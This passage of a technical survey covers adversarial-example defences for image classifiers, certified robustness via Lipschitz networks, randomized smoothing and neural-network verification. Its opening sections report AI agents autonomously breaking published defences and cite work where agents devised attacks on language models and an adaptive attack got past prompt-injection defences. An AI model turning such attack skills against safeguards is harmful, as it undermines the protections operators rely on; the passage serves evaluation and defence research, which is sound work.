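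Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe in an earlier version how they assembled the test. They started from 612,495 research papers, narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still did not work after several hours of effort. The 46 papers with working code provided 51 implementations, because some papers had more than one. For comparison, they added 24 defences that had been rewritten to be short and readable for a self-study course.

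In the July 2025 conference version, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Success on the simplified, textbook-style defences was a poor guide to success on real research code. Working alone, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75%, but on the real ones they broke 30% and 13%.

The earlier version shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. It made a single-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. Many of these failures are therefore not evidence of robustness.

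The 37% is a share of all the defences, so even a perfect agent would score below 100% if some of them are robust by this standard. A network like that of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under attack, counts as unbroken because its accuracy under attack is still above 43.65%, half its clean accuracy.

Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for 2026 models, and the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 figures are almost certainly out of date. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues called Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models at writing software exploits in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026). In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. In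 *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive attack got past four of five defences that had stopped a fixed set of malicious instructions hidden in text. None of this work concerns image classifiers, but breaking their defences requires many of the same skills: reading a defence's code, finding its weak point and revising an attack that fails.

In early 2025, an agent's attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip an adaptive test. Designers can now run many attempts before they publish. Attackers can do the same, which makes it riskier to rely on a defence that has survived only because no expert has examined it.

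Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate a defence comprehensively, but they had fixed suites such as AutoAttack in mind. Their argument applies less strongly to an agent that reads the code and designs a new loss, which is closer to what they did by hand. If an agent's attack fails, evaluators need to check whether the agent ever got the defence running, or they will mistake messy code for robustness. If the attack succeeds, a separate program should confirm that the images are within the budget, since an agent can make the same mistake as Zhang's team.

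### A checklist for a credible evaluation

The case reports suggest the following requirements:

- **A testable claim.** State the accuracy, norm, budget and attacker's knowledge, and release the code and weights.
- **A plausibility check.** Compare the claim with what people can still recognise and with the best adversarially trained models.
- **An attack on the finished defence.** Design it after fixing every detail, include every component, and design it again if the defence changes.
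- **A loss that tracks success.** Raising it should always bring the attack closer to fooling the whole system.
- **Proper treatment of randomness.** Average gradients over many draws, and test both clean and attacked images repeatedly.
- **More than one kind of search.** Include attacks that need no gradients, and attacks transferred from a nearly identical model without the suspect component.
- **Enough effort.** Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and check that a very large budget brings it to zero.
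- **The worst result for each image.** Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does.
- **A test of the attack.** Run it on a model that is known to be vulnerable, save the altered images, and check them with a separate program.
- **A comparison without the defence.** Measure the underlying network alone, since it may account for all the robustness.

A defence that passes an evaluation has survived the attacks its evaluators thought of, at one budget and under one norm. How far a later attack might lower its measured accuracy is a matter of judgement, but a simple defence that many people have attacked deserves more trust than a complicated new one. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that only to about 44%. The multi-resolution ensemble lost 51 percentage points within months,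 although both original scores came from tests that were respectable at the time.

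## Proofs for networks built with bounded sensitivity

Unlike a score from an attack test, a sound proof of robustness cannot be overturned by a stronger attack. Such proofs can take little computation if the network is built with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. A designer can then run the network once on an image and use L to calculate a distance within which no change to the image can alter the network's answer.

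### From the lead to a guaranteed radius

Call the gap between the highest class score and the next highest the lead. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the list of scores moves by a Euclidean length of at most L‖δ‖₂. The attacker makes the best use of that movement by lowering the top score and raising its closest rival by the same amount a. This movement has length √(a² + a²) = √2·a, so a is at most L‖δ‖₂/√2, and the lead shrinks by at most 2a = √2·L‖δ‖₂. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

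‖δ‖₂ < lead / (√2 · L)

With a lead of 0.9 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.9/1.414, or about 0.64. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not enlarge it, because the lead and L would both grow tenfold.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the result for other norms too. Under ℓ∞, every score can move by the full L‖δ‖∞, so the radius is the lead divided by 2L, with L measured in that norm. Nearly all work on images uses ℓ2.

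### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

Ordinary training produces a network with an unknown L, and no efficient general method exists for computing it exactly. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a quick upper bound. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer stretches its input in any direction. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1.

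The product of the layers' constants is a valid upper bound, but it assumes that every layer stretches a change as much as it can. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. For 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is about a million, and a lead of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.000007. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) found that fast bounds are also loose for conventional ResNets.

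Ordinary networks really are sensitive, so a better estimate of L would not give them a useful guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a ResNet-56 whose lead on one CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its true L must be at least about 100. On the same image, a network built to have L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

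With orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the constant of the whole stack instead of overestimating it. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, and all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so a stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, however deep it is.

### Keeping the layers orthogonal

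Capping each layer's largest singular value at 1 would be enough for the guarantee, but the smaller singular values would then shrink the signal. If 30 layers each shrink an important direction by a fifth, about 0.1% of it remains, and the lead shrinks with it. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds an object detector from such layers, keeps all the singular values close to 1 because small ones also weaken the gradients during training.

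An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies:

- Add a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. This is simple, but it leaves the layers only nearly orthogonal, so the bound on L is no longer strict.
- Train a free matrix θ and calculate the weights from it, for example as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal whatever θ is. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single angle, and the exponential is a rotation by that angle. The drawback is that every layer has to evaluate the formula at every training step.
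- Start with an orthogonal W and let the optimizer move it only by rotations.

Convolutions are harder to constrain because a small filter sliding over an image corresponds to a very large matrix. Some methods apply the formula at each spatial frequency, which adds Fourier transforms to every layer. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

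### Activations and losses that enlarge the lead

ReLU keeps the sensitivity bound but discards information. For example, it turns the pair (−1, 3) into (0, 3), losing the −1. Many certified networks instead use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs. It turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), which keeps both values and therefore the vector's length.

A network with L = 1 can still have certificates close to zero if nothing in its training rewards a large lead. Certification at radius ε requires a lead above √2·L·ε, so one loss charges for any shortfall:

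max(0, √2·L·ε − lead of the correct class)

GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. If the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.5, with L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the artificial class scores 3.21 and wins, so the prediction has no certificate at that radius. Ordinary training with the artificial class included then trains the network to score the correct class above it. A later version, EMMA, adjusts the required lead for each image according to which rival class is close.

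Generated training images help here, as they do in adversarial training. According to Brau and colleagues, these images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points.

### How LipNeXt works

Most certified networks had 32 million parameters or fewer, and enlarging them soon stopped helping. That was a serious limit if Bubeck and Sellke are right that robustness requires size. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024) cites further work showing that tight Lipschitz certificates need even more capacity. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) reached 2 billion parameters by maintaining orthogonality with little computation and dropping convolutions.

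Each weight matrix X starts orthogonal, and the optimizer updates it as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient and remove the part that would break orthogonality.
2. Use the rest, together with the learning rate, to form a small matrix Δ that satisfies Δᵀ = −Δ.
3. Replace X with X · exp(Δ).

The exponential of such a Δ is a rotation, so X stays orthogonal. Computing it in full is slow, but large networks train with small steps, and for a small Δ the first terms of the series are enough:

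exp(Δ) ≈ I + Δ + ½Δ²

LipNeXt adds one or two terms for medium-sized updates and computes the full exponential only for large ones. The shortcut requires at most five extra matrix multiplications per update.

The small errors add up. In two dimensions, the shortened formula for a rotation by 0.03 radians lengthens a vector by about one part in ten million, so 100,000 such updates would stretch it by 1%. Hu and colleagues therefore reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. At regular intervals they also go back several steps and apply only half of the accumulated rotation, which stabilizes training. Without the resets, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

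The network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels turns fine black and white stripes into uniform grey, which erases the difference between some images. Hu and colleagues proved that if a convolution treats each channel separately and wraps around at the image's edges, it preserves all distances only when its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just moves the image, apart from a possible change of sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts, which need no trained weights. One block works like this:

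1. Add a learned value to each position, so that later layers can tell where a feature is.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the other three-quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, apply another orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

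No step can increase the distance between two inputs. Taking absolute values can reduce it. For example, 3 and −1 are 4 apart, but their absolute values are only 2 apart. After the last block, the network reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values, which cannot increase the distance either.

Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were.

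### ImageNet results

Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius, so the two halves of each row below describe different networks.

| Model | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
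| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but it has about 23 times as many parameters. With generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of that LipNeXt. LipNeXt might gain from them as well, since on CIFAR-10 a 512-million-parameter version with generated images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. At radius 1, the 8-point gain is over a single older model with a fortieth of the parameters, so it is weak evidence of how much the design contributed.

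The benefit of size is clearer in tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Making the network four times as wide, which takes about 16 times the parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth beyond 32 blocks helped little, as going to 128 blocks raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### How small the certified changes are

Changing all 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of

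(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1

This is six times the larger certified radius and 43 times the smaller one. A radius of 1 covers a change of one brightness level in up to 65,025 of the values (43%), while a radius of 36/255 covers the same change in up to 1,296 (less than 1%).

LipNeXt's 22.4% accuracy on ImageNet is guaranteed, but only against much smaller changes than those used in the attacks under which the best adversarially trained models keep about 60%. The radii are closer on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy gap is still large. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt has 55.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), while the best adversarially trained networks keep about 85% accuracy under attack at 0.5.

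### Setting L to balance accuracy and robustness

Most designers fix L at 1. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with other values. The second column below gives the lead needed for a certificate at 36/255, calculated from the radius formula.

| L | Lead needed at 36/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
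| 1 | 0.2 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 6.4 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 25.6 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

A large L lets the network separate similar images sharply, which helps clean accuracy. But a lead of 7 over each of the nine other classes already gives the right class a probability of 99%, so enlarging that lead to 25.6 would barely reduce the training loss. At L = 1, the network is so constrained that it does worse than at L = 4 on all three measures. Designers who keep L at 1 can loosen the constraint by rescaling the scores inside the loss, which has the same effect as raising L.

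LiST adjusts L automatically based on calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. After each pass through the training data, it finds the number T by which to divide the scores so that the network's confidence is accurate on held-out images. It then replaces L with L/T. For example, if an overconfident network had L = 40 and T = 1.25, L would become 32. In tests with starting values between 0.01 and 10, L settled near 35 every time.

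The resulting network had 86.59% clean accuracy and 34.52% certified accuracy at 36/255. Good calibration is useful, but it has no particular connection to an attacker's strength. Someone who expects attacks can use a larger margin in the loss. One such setting raised certified accuracy to 63.06% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.93%, while confidence stayed well calibrated.

In the same experiments, an adversarially trained network had 86.99% clean accuracy, almost the same as the first LiST network. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it kept 61.88% accuracy, while LiST kept 43.29%. Choosing LiST for its certificates therefore lowers measured robustness by roughly 19 points at that budget.

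### What a certificate covers

Certified answers are stable but not always correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports tests in which one CIFAR-10 network had a certificate at radius 0.141 for 46.12% of test images. Only 35.95% of test images were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certified answers were wrong.

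This matters in deployment, when nobody knows the right label. If an attacker has moved an image well past the class boundary, the network can issue a valid certificate for the wrong answer. An operator who treats certificates as a sign that an image is genuine would be misled.

The guarantee also holds only for the stated norm and radius. Changing a 50-by-50-pixel patch of a photograph from black to white is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 87, so a certificate of radius 1 gives no protection against a sticker. Rotating a picture slightly also changes many pixels by large amounts.

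An image without a certificate may still be robust. With L = 128, Chiron and colleagues could certify fewer than 1% of images at 36/255, yet nearly a third withstood AutoAttack at more than three times that distance. L describes the worst amplification anywhere, and the amplification around most images may be far lower.

### Errors in the certifier and in the arithmetic

A proof protects a deployed system only if the software matches the mathematics. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration approaches the value from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small, which is safe. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST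 test images at a radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance.

A subtler problem is that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray found false certificates from a certifier whose own calculations were exact and formally verified, but in three normally trained networks they appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. An attack on the certified test images at the standard radii found no false certificates.

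An attacker who supplies the weights can exploit rounding errors much more effectively. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, but in the usual 32-bit format, numbers just below a million are spaced about 0.06 apart, so the small differences that carry the signal pick up large errors. Clean accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates. An organisation that buys a certified model from an untrusted supplier should therefore check the arithmetic as well as L.

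Murray's remedy increases the lead required for a certificate by a bound on the rounding error. This lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Higher-precision measurements before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. With 16-bit numbers, the method could not certify anything. Murray tested fully connected networks much smaller than LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's guarantee therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

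### Certificates for segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to separate road from pavement. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated the maximum number of pixels an attacker could cause to be reclassified. A single certificate for the whole picture would be too strict, since one reclassified pixel would void it.

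Each pixel has its own lead and so its own radius r. Because L limits the combined movement of all the scores, the attacker has to share one budget among the pixels. Changing a set of them is possible only if

sum of r² over the set ≤ ε²

The certifier sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the next one would push the total above ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attacker with ε = 0.1 could change at most 100 of them. The true maximum is usually lower, because there may be no single change to the image that moves all those scores in the required directions.

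On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the method guaranteed that at least 81.80% of pixels stayed correct at ε = 0.1, taking about a tenth of a second per image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A method based on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, certified 83.13% but needed about a minute. Speed is the main advantage here, since a car cannot wait a minute for each result. But an ε of 0.1 is very small for an image with over three million colour values. It allows a change of one brightness level in about 650 of them.

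A valid guarantee can still be weak. Massena and colleagues trained a network to mark polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in pictures from inside the bowel. They could guarantee only that an attacker could make the network miss at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels at ε = 0.1, and at most 87.1% at ε = 0.3.

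## Guarantees from noisy voting and formal verification

Lipschitz certificates require a network built and trained for the purpose. Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier by taking a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Formal verification uses software to search for a proof that no permitted change to the image alters a finished network's prediction, without modifying the network.

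### A majority vote under noise

Lécuyer and colleagues proposed the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much it guarantees. Take any classifier f and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that f returns most often on such copies. If f returns this class with probability p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, the answer cannot change as long as

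‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The other classes share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B can be no larger than that. Using this limit and writing p for p_A simplifies the radius to

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the worst possible classifier. An attacker's change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. Among all classifiers that initially give the class 99% of the votes, the one whose vote share falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. After a change of length 0.5, or one standard deviation, the boundary is 1.33 standard deviations away and the class still gets 91% of the votes. After a change of length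 1.16, the boundary runs through the centre and the vote is tied. Under every other classifier with the same starting share, the class keeps at least as many votes, so the proof needs no knowledge of the network. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require such knowledge.

The noise is far larger than the attack. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 194 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

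### What a finite number of votes can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p, by a method that overshoots at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

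If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.15. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. After n unanimous votes the bound is 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius as follows:

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Voting on a thousand times as many noisy copies of an image makes the largest perturbation that can be certified only two and a half times larger. Adding more noise raises this limit faster, but it also obscures more of the image.

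Classifying an image without certifying the answer takes fewer votes. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system abstain with a change just inside the certified radius, which cannot reverse the true majority but can bring the vote close to a tie. If abstentions go to human reviewers, an attacker could overwhelm them.

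### Adding a diffusion denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on them. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by placing a specially trained denoiser in front of it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced that denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and used an ordinary classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Because the randomized smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, it covers the denoiser and classifier together. A purifier that uses the same components without counting votes over noisy copies of the input has no such guarantee.

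The diffusion model runs only once on each copy. A single run gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, whereas the usual many small steps add fresh noise and introduce details that can belong to another class. Using a single run probably explains why the method does worse at large radii, which need heavy noise. At a radius of 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1%, against 23.4% for the best earlier method. In a test on CIFAR-10, a multi-step sampler that adds no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy on very noisy images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

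Later work adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to find images in which the denoiser has invented content, and leaves them out of the fine-tuning. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) do nearly the opposite, searching for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify and then training on the result. Their figures are the highest in the table below, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error is four to five percentage points.

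*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) merges the two models into one. It trains a network to give nearly the same internal representation to an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tunes it to classify. Classifying each noisy copy then takes one pass through the network.

### Choosing the noise for each image

No single noise level works well for every radius. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes, the system cannot certify a radius above 0.80, while σ = 1 lowers accuracy at small radii. If the system chose σ separately for each image to avoid this trade-off, the proof would no longer apply, because an attacker could change the image so that the system chose a different σ.

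*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) closed this gap by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One noisy vote selects σ and certifies a radius within which that selection cannot change. A second vote uses the selected σ to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii, and their failure probabilities add up.

| Method | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
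|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper model | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The last row describes one system at all four radii, while the other rows use the best noise level for each radius, which makes their results look better. Even so, adapting the noise gained little on ImageNet. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 without fine-tuning beat their adaptive system at the three smaller radii, certifying 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. It certified nothing at 2.0, where a fixed σ of 1 reached 24.0%. The 9% to 17% gains that Sun and colleagues report are relative improvements over an earlier adaptive method.

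### The cost of voting

Lei and colleagues measured how long several methods take to certify one ImageNet image on the same type of graphics processor. Carlini and colleagues' method took almost four minutes with 10,000 noisy copies of the image. A version with several denoising steps and repeated classification took 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues' smaller model took six seconds and certified 62.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 64.6% for the 52-minute method. Their deeper model took 101 seconds with 100,000 copies.

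Six seconds is still too slow for a car or a busy checkpoint. *RRISE* (2026) identifies repeated sampling as the main obstacle when a system must answer quickly. Some methods stop sampling early on easy images, which keeps the guarantee and reduces the average computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) instead proposes a substitute for the certificate that takes less computation and is calibrated to be right at a stated rate on average over images. This is a poor fit for security because an attacker can look for images where the substitute is wrong.

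Smoothing can also protect an encoder that several systems share. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the clean image's embedding and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any change of length up to ε, the similarity between the smoothed embedding of the attacked image and the original clean embedding is at least

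2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. If c = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the similarity stays above about 0.75. When a system chooses the caption or class whose embedding is most similar, this bound can certify the final answer. When a language model writes a free-form answer from the embedding, the bound limits only what the model receives.

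### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

As with Lipschitz networks, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 6.1 to cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Even if the winning class gets 99% of the votes, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 2.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would obscure almost all of the image.

Changing the kind of noise does not solve the problem. In 2020, Blum and colleagues proved that any noise able to certify an ℓ∞ budget ε for every classifier must have a standard deviation of order ε√d in nearly all d pixel values. Kumar and colleagues proved the same year that, for several common kinds of noise, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. These proofs apply to certificates based only on vote shares, so a method that uses more information about the classifier could in principle do better.

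Higher resolution is less damaging than the formula suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the information. σ can therefore grow with the resolution, which offsets some of the loss.

### Why exact checking is hard

A verifier takes a network, an image and a perturbation budget, and tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown".

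The activations make verification difficult. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But if 30 neurons could be either on or off under perturbations within the budget, there are up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the instance has a solution. A method that verified every ReLU network efficiently would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification is too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. But the theorem concerns the worst case,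 and many networks are much easier to verify.

### Interval bounds, linear bounds and splitting

A small example shows how verifiers avoid trying every combination. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

lead = h₁ − h₂ − 0.35

On the clean input (0.6, 0.4) the lead is 0.45. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.2, so x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. The answer is safe if the lead stays positive throughout these ranges.

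Interval bound propagation passes the lowest and highest possible values through one layer at a time. It gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4 for h₁ and 0 to 0.6 for h₂. The lead is then at least 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.35 = −0.35, which is too low to prove that the lead stays positive. The bound is loose because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.8, but x₁ cannot have both values at once.

Linear bounds keep track of such connections. The input of h₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, and over that range the neuron's output never exceeds the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Since h₁ is always on, substituting the line for h₂ gives

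lead ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5

which is at least −0.05. This is much closer, but still not a proof.

Branch and bound splits the problem at the undecided neuron, h₂. If h₂ is on, the lead is 2x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. If it is off, the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.25. The lead is positive in both cases, so no permitted change can alter the answer. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every case or runs out of time.

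The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas and runs them on graphics processors. The straight line that bounds a ReLU from below can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the overall bound. It also uses the condition from each split when computing later bounds, which makes them tighter. For small networks, it can pass the remaining problem to a general-purpose optimisation solver.

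### Training networks for verification

Interval bounds on an ordinarily trained deep network quickly become useless, because each layer widens them. Designers can train against the bounds by calculating the worst class scores that the intervals allow for each training image and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on those scores. The perturbation budget usually starts at zero and increases slowly during training.

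The resulting networks are easier to verify but less accurate. Cohen and colleagues quote an observation that many weights fall to exactly zero in networks trained with a related bound. Newer methods mix the loss from the bounds with the loss from an actual attack, which constrains the network less. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues reported in 2024 that such a mixture gave about 63% certified accuracy and 80% clean accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and about 35% and 53% at 8/255. At the larger budget, the best adversarially trained network has 73.71% accuracy under attack. Part of the gap may be real robustness that nobody can prove, but the networks also differ greatly in size and training data.

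### The verification competition

Verifiers compete each year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set could total at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100. Of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

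The networks in the competition vary enormously in size. ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs per network. VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, has about 138 million parameters. Verifiers cannot necessarily prove VGG-16 robust at the standard budget, even though the competition includes it. Verification difficulty depends more on how many neurons an attacker could switch on or off than on the number of parameters, and a tiny budget leaves few such neurons. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, and then only on specially trained networks. Bounding methods have advanced since, but NNV, a 2025 entrant, includes a sampling method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

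### Certificates against patches

Certificates for small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes do not protect against stickers, but defenders can exploit a sticker's limited area.

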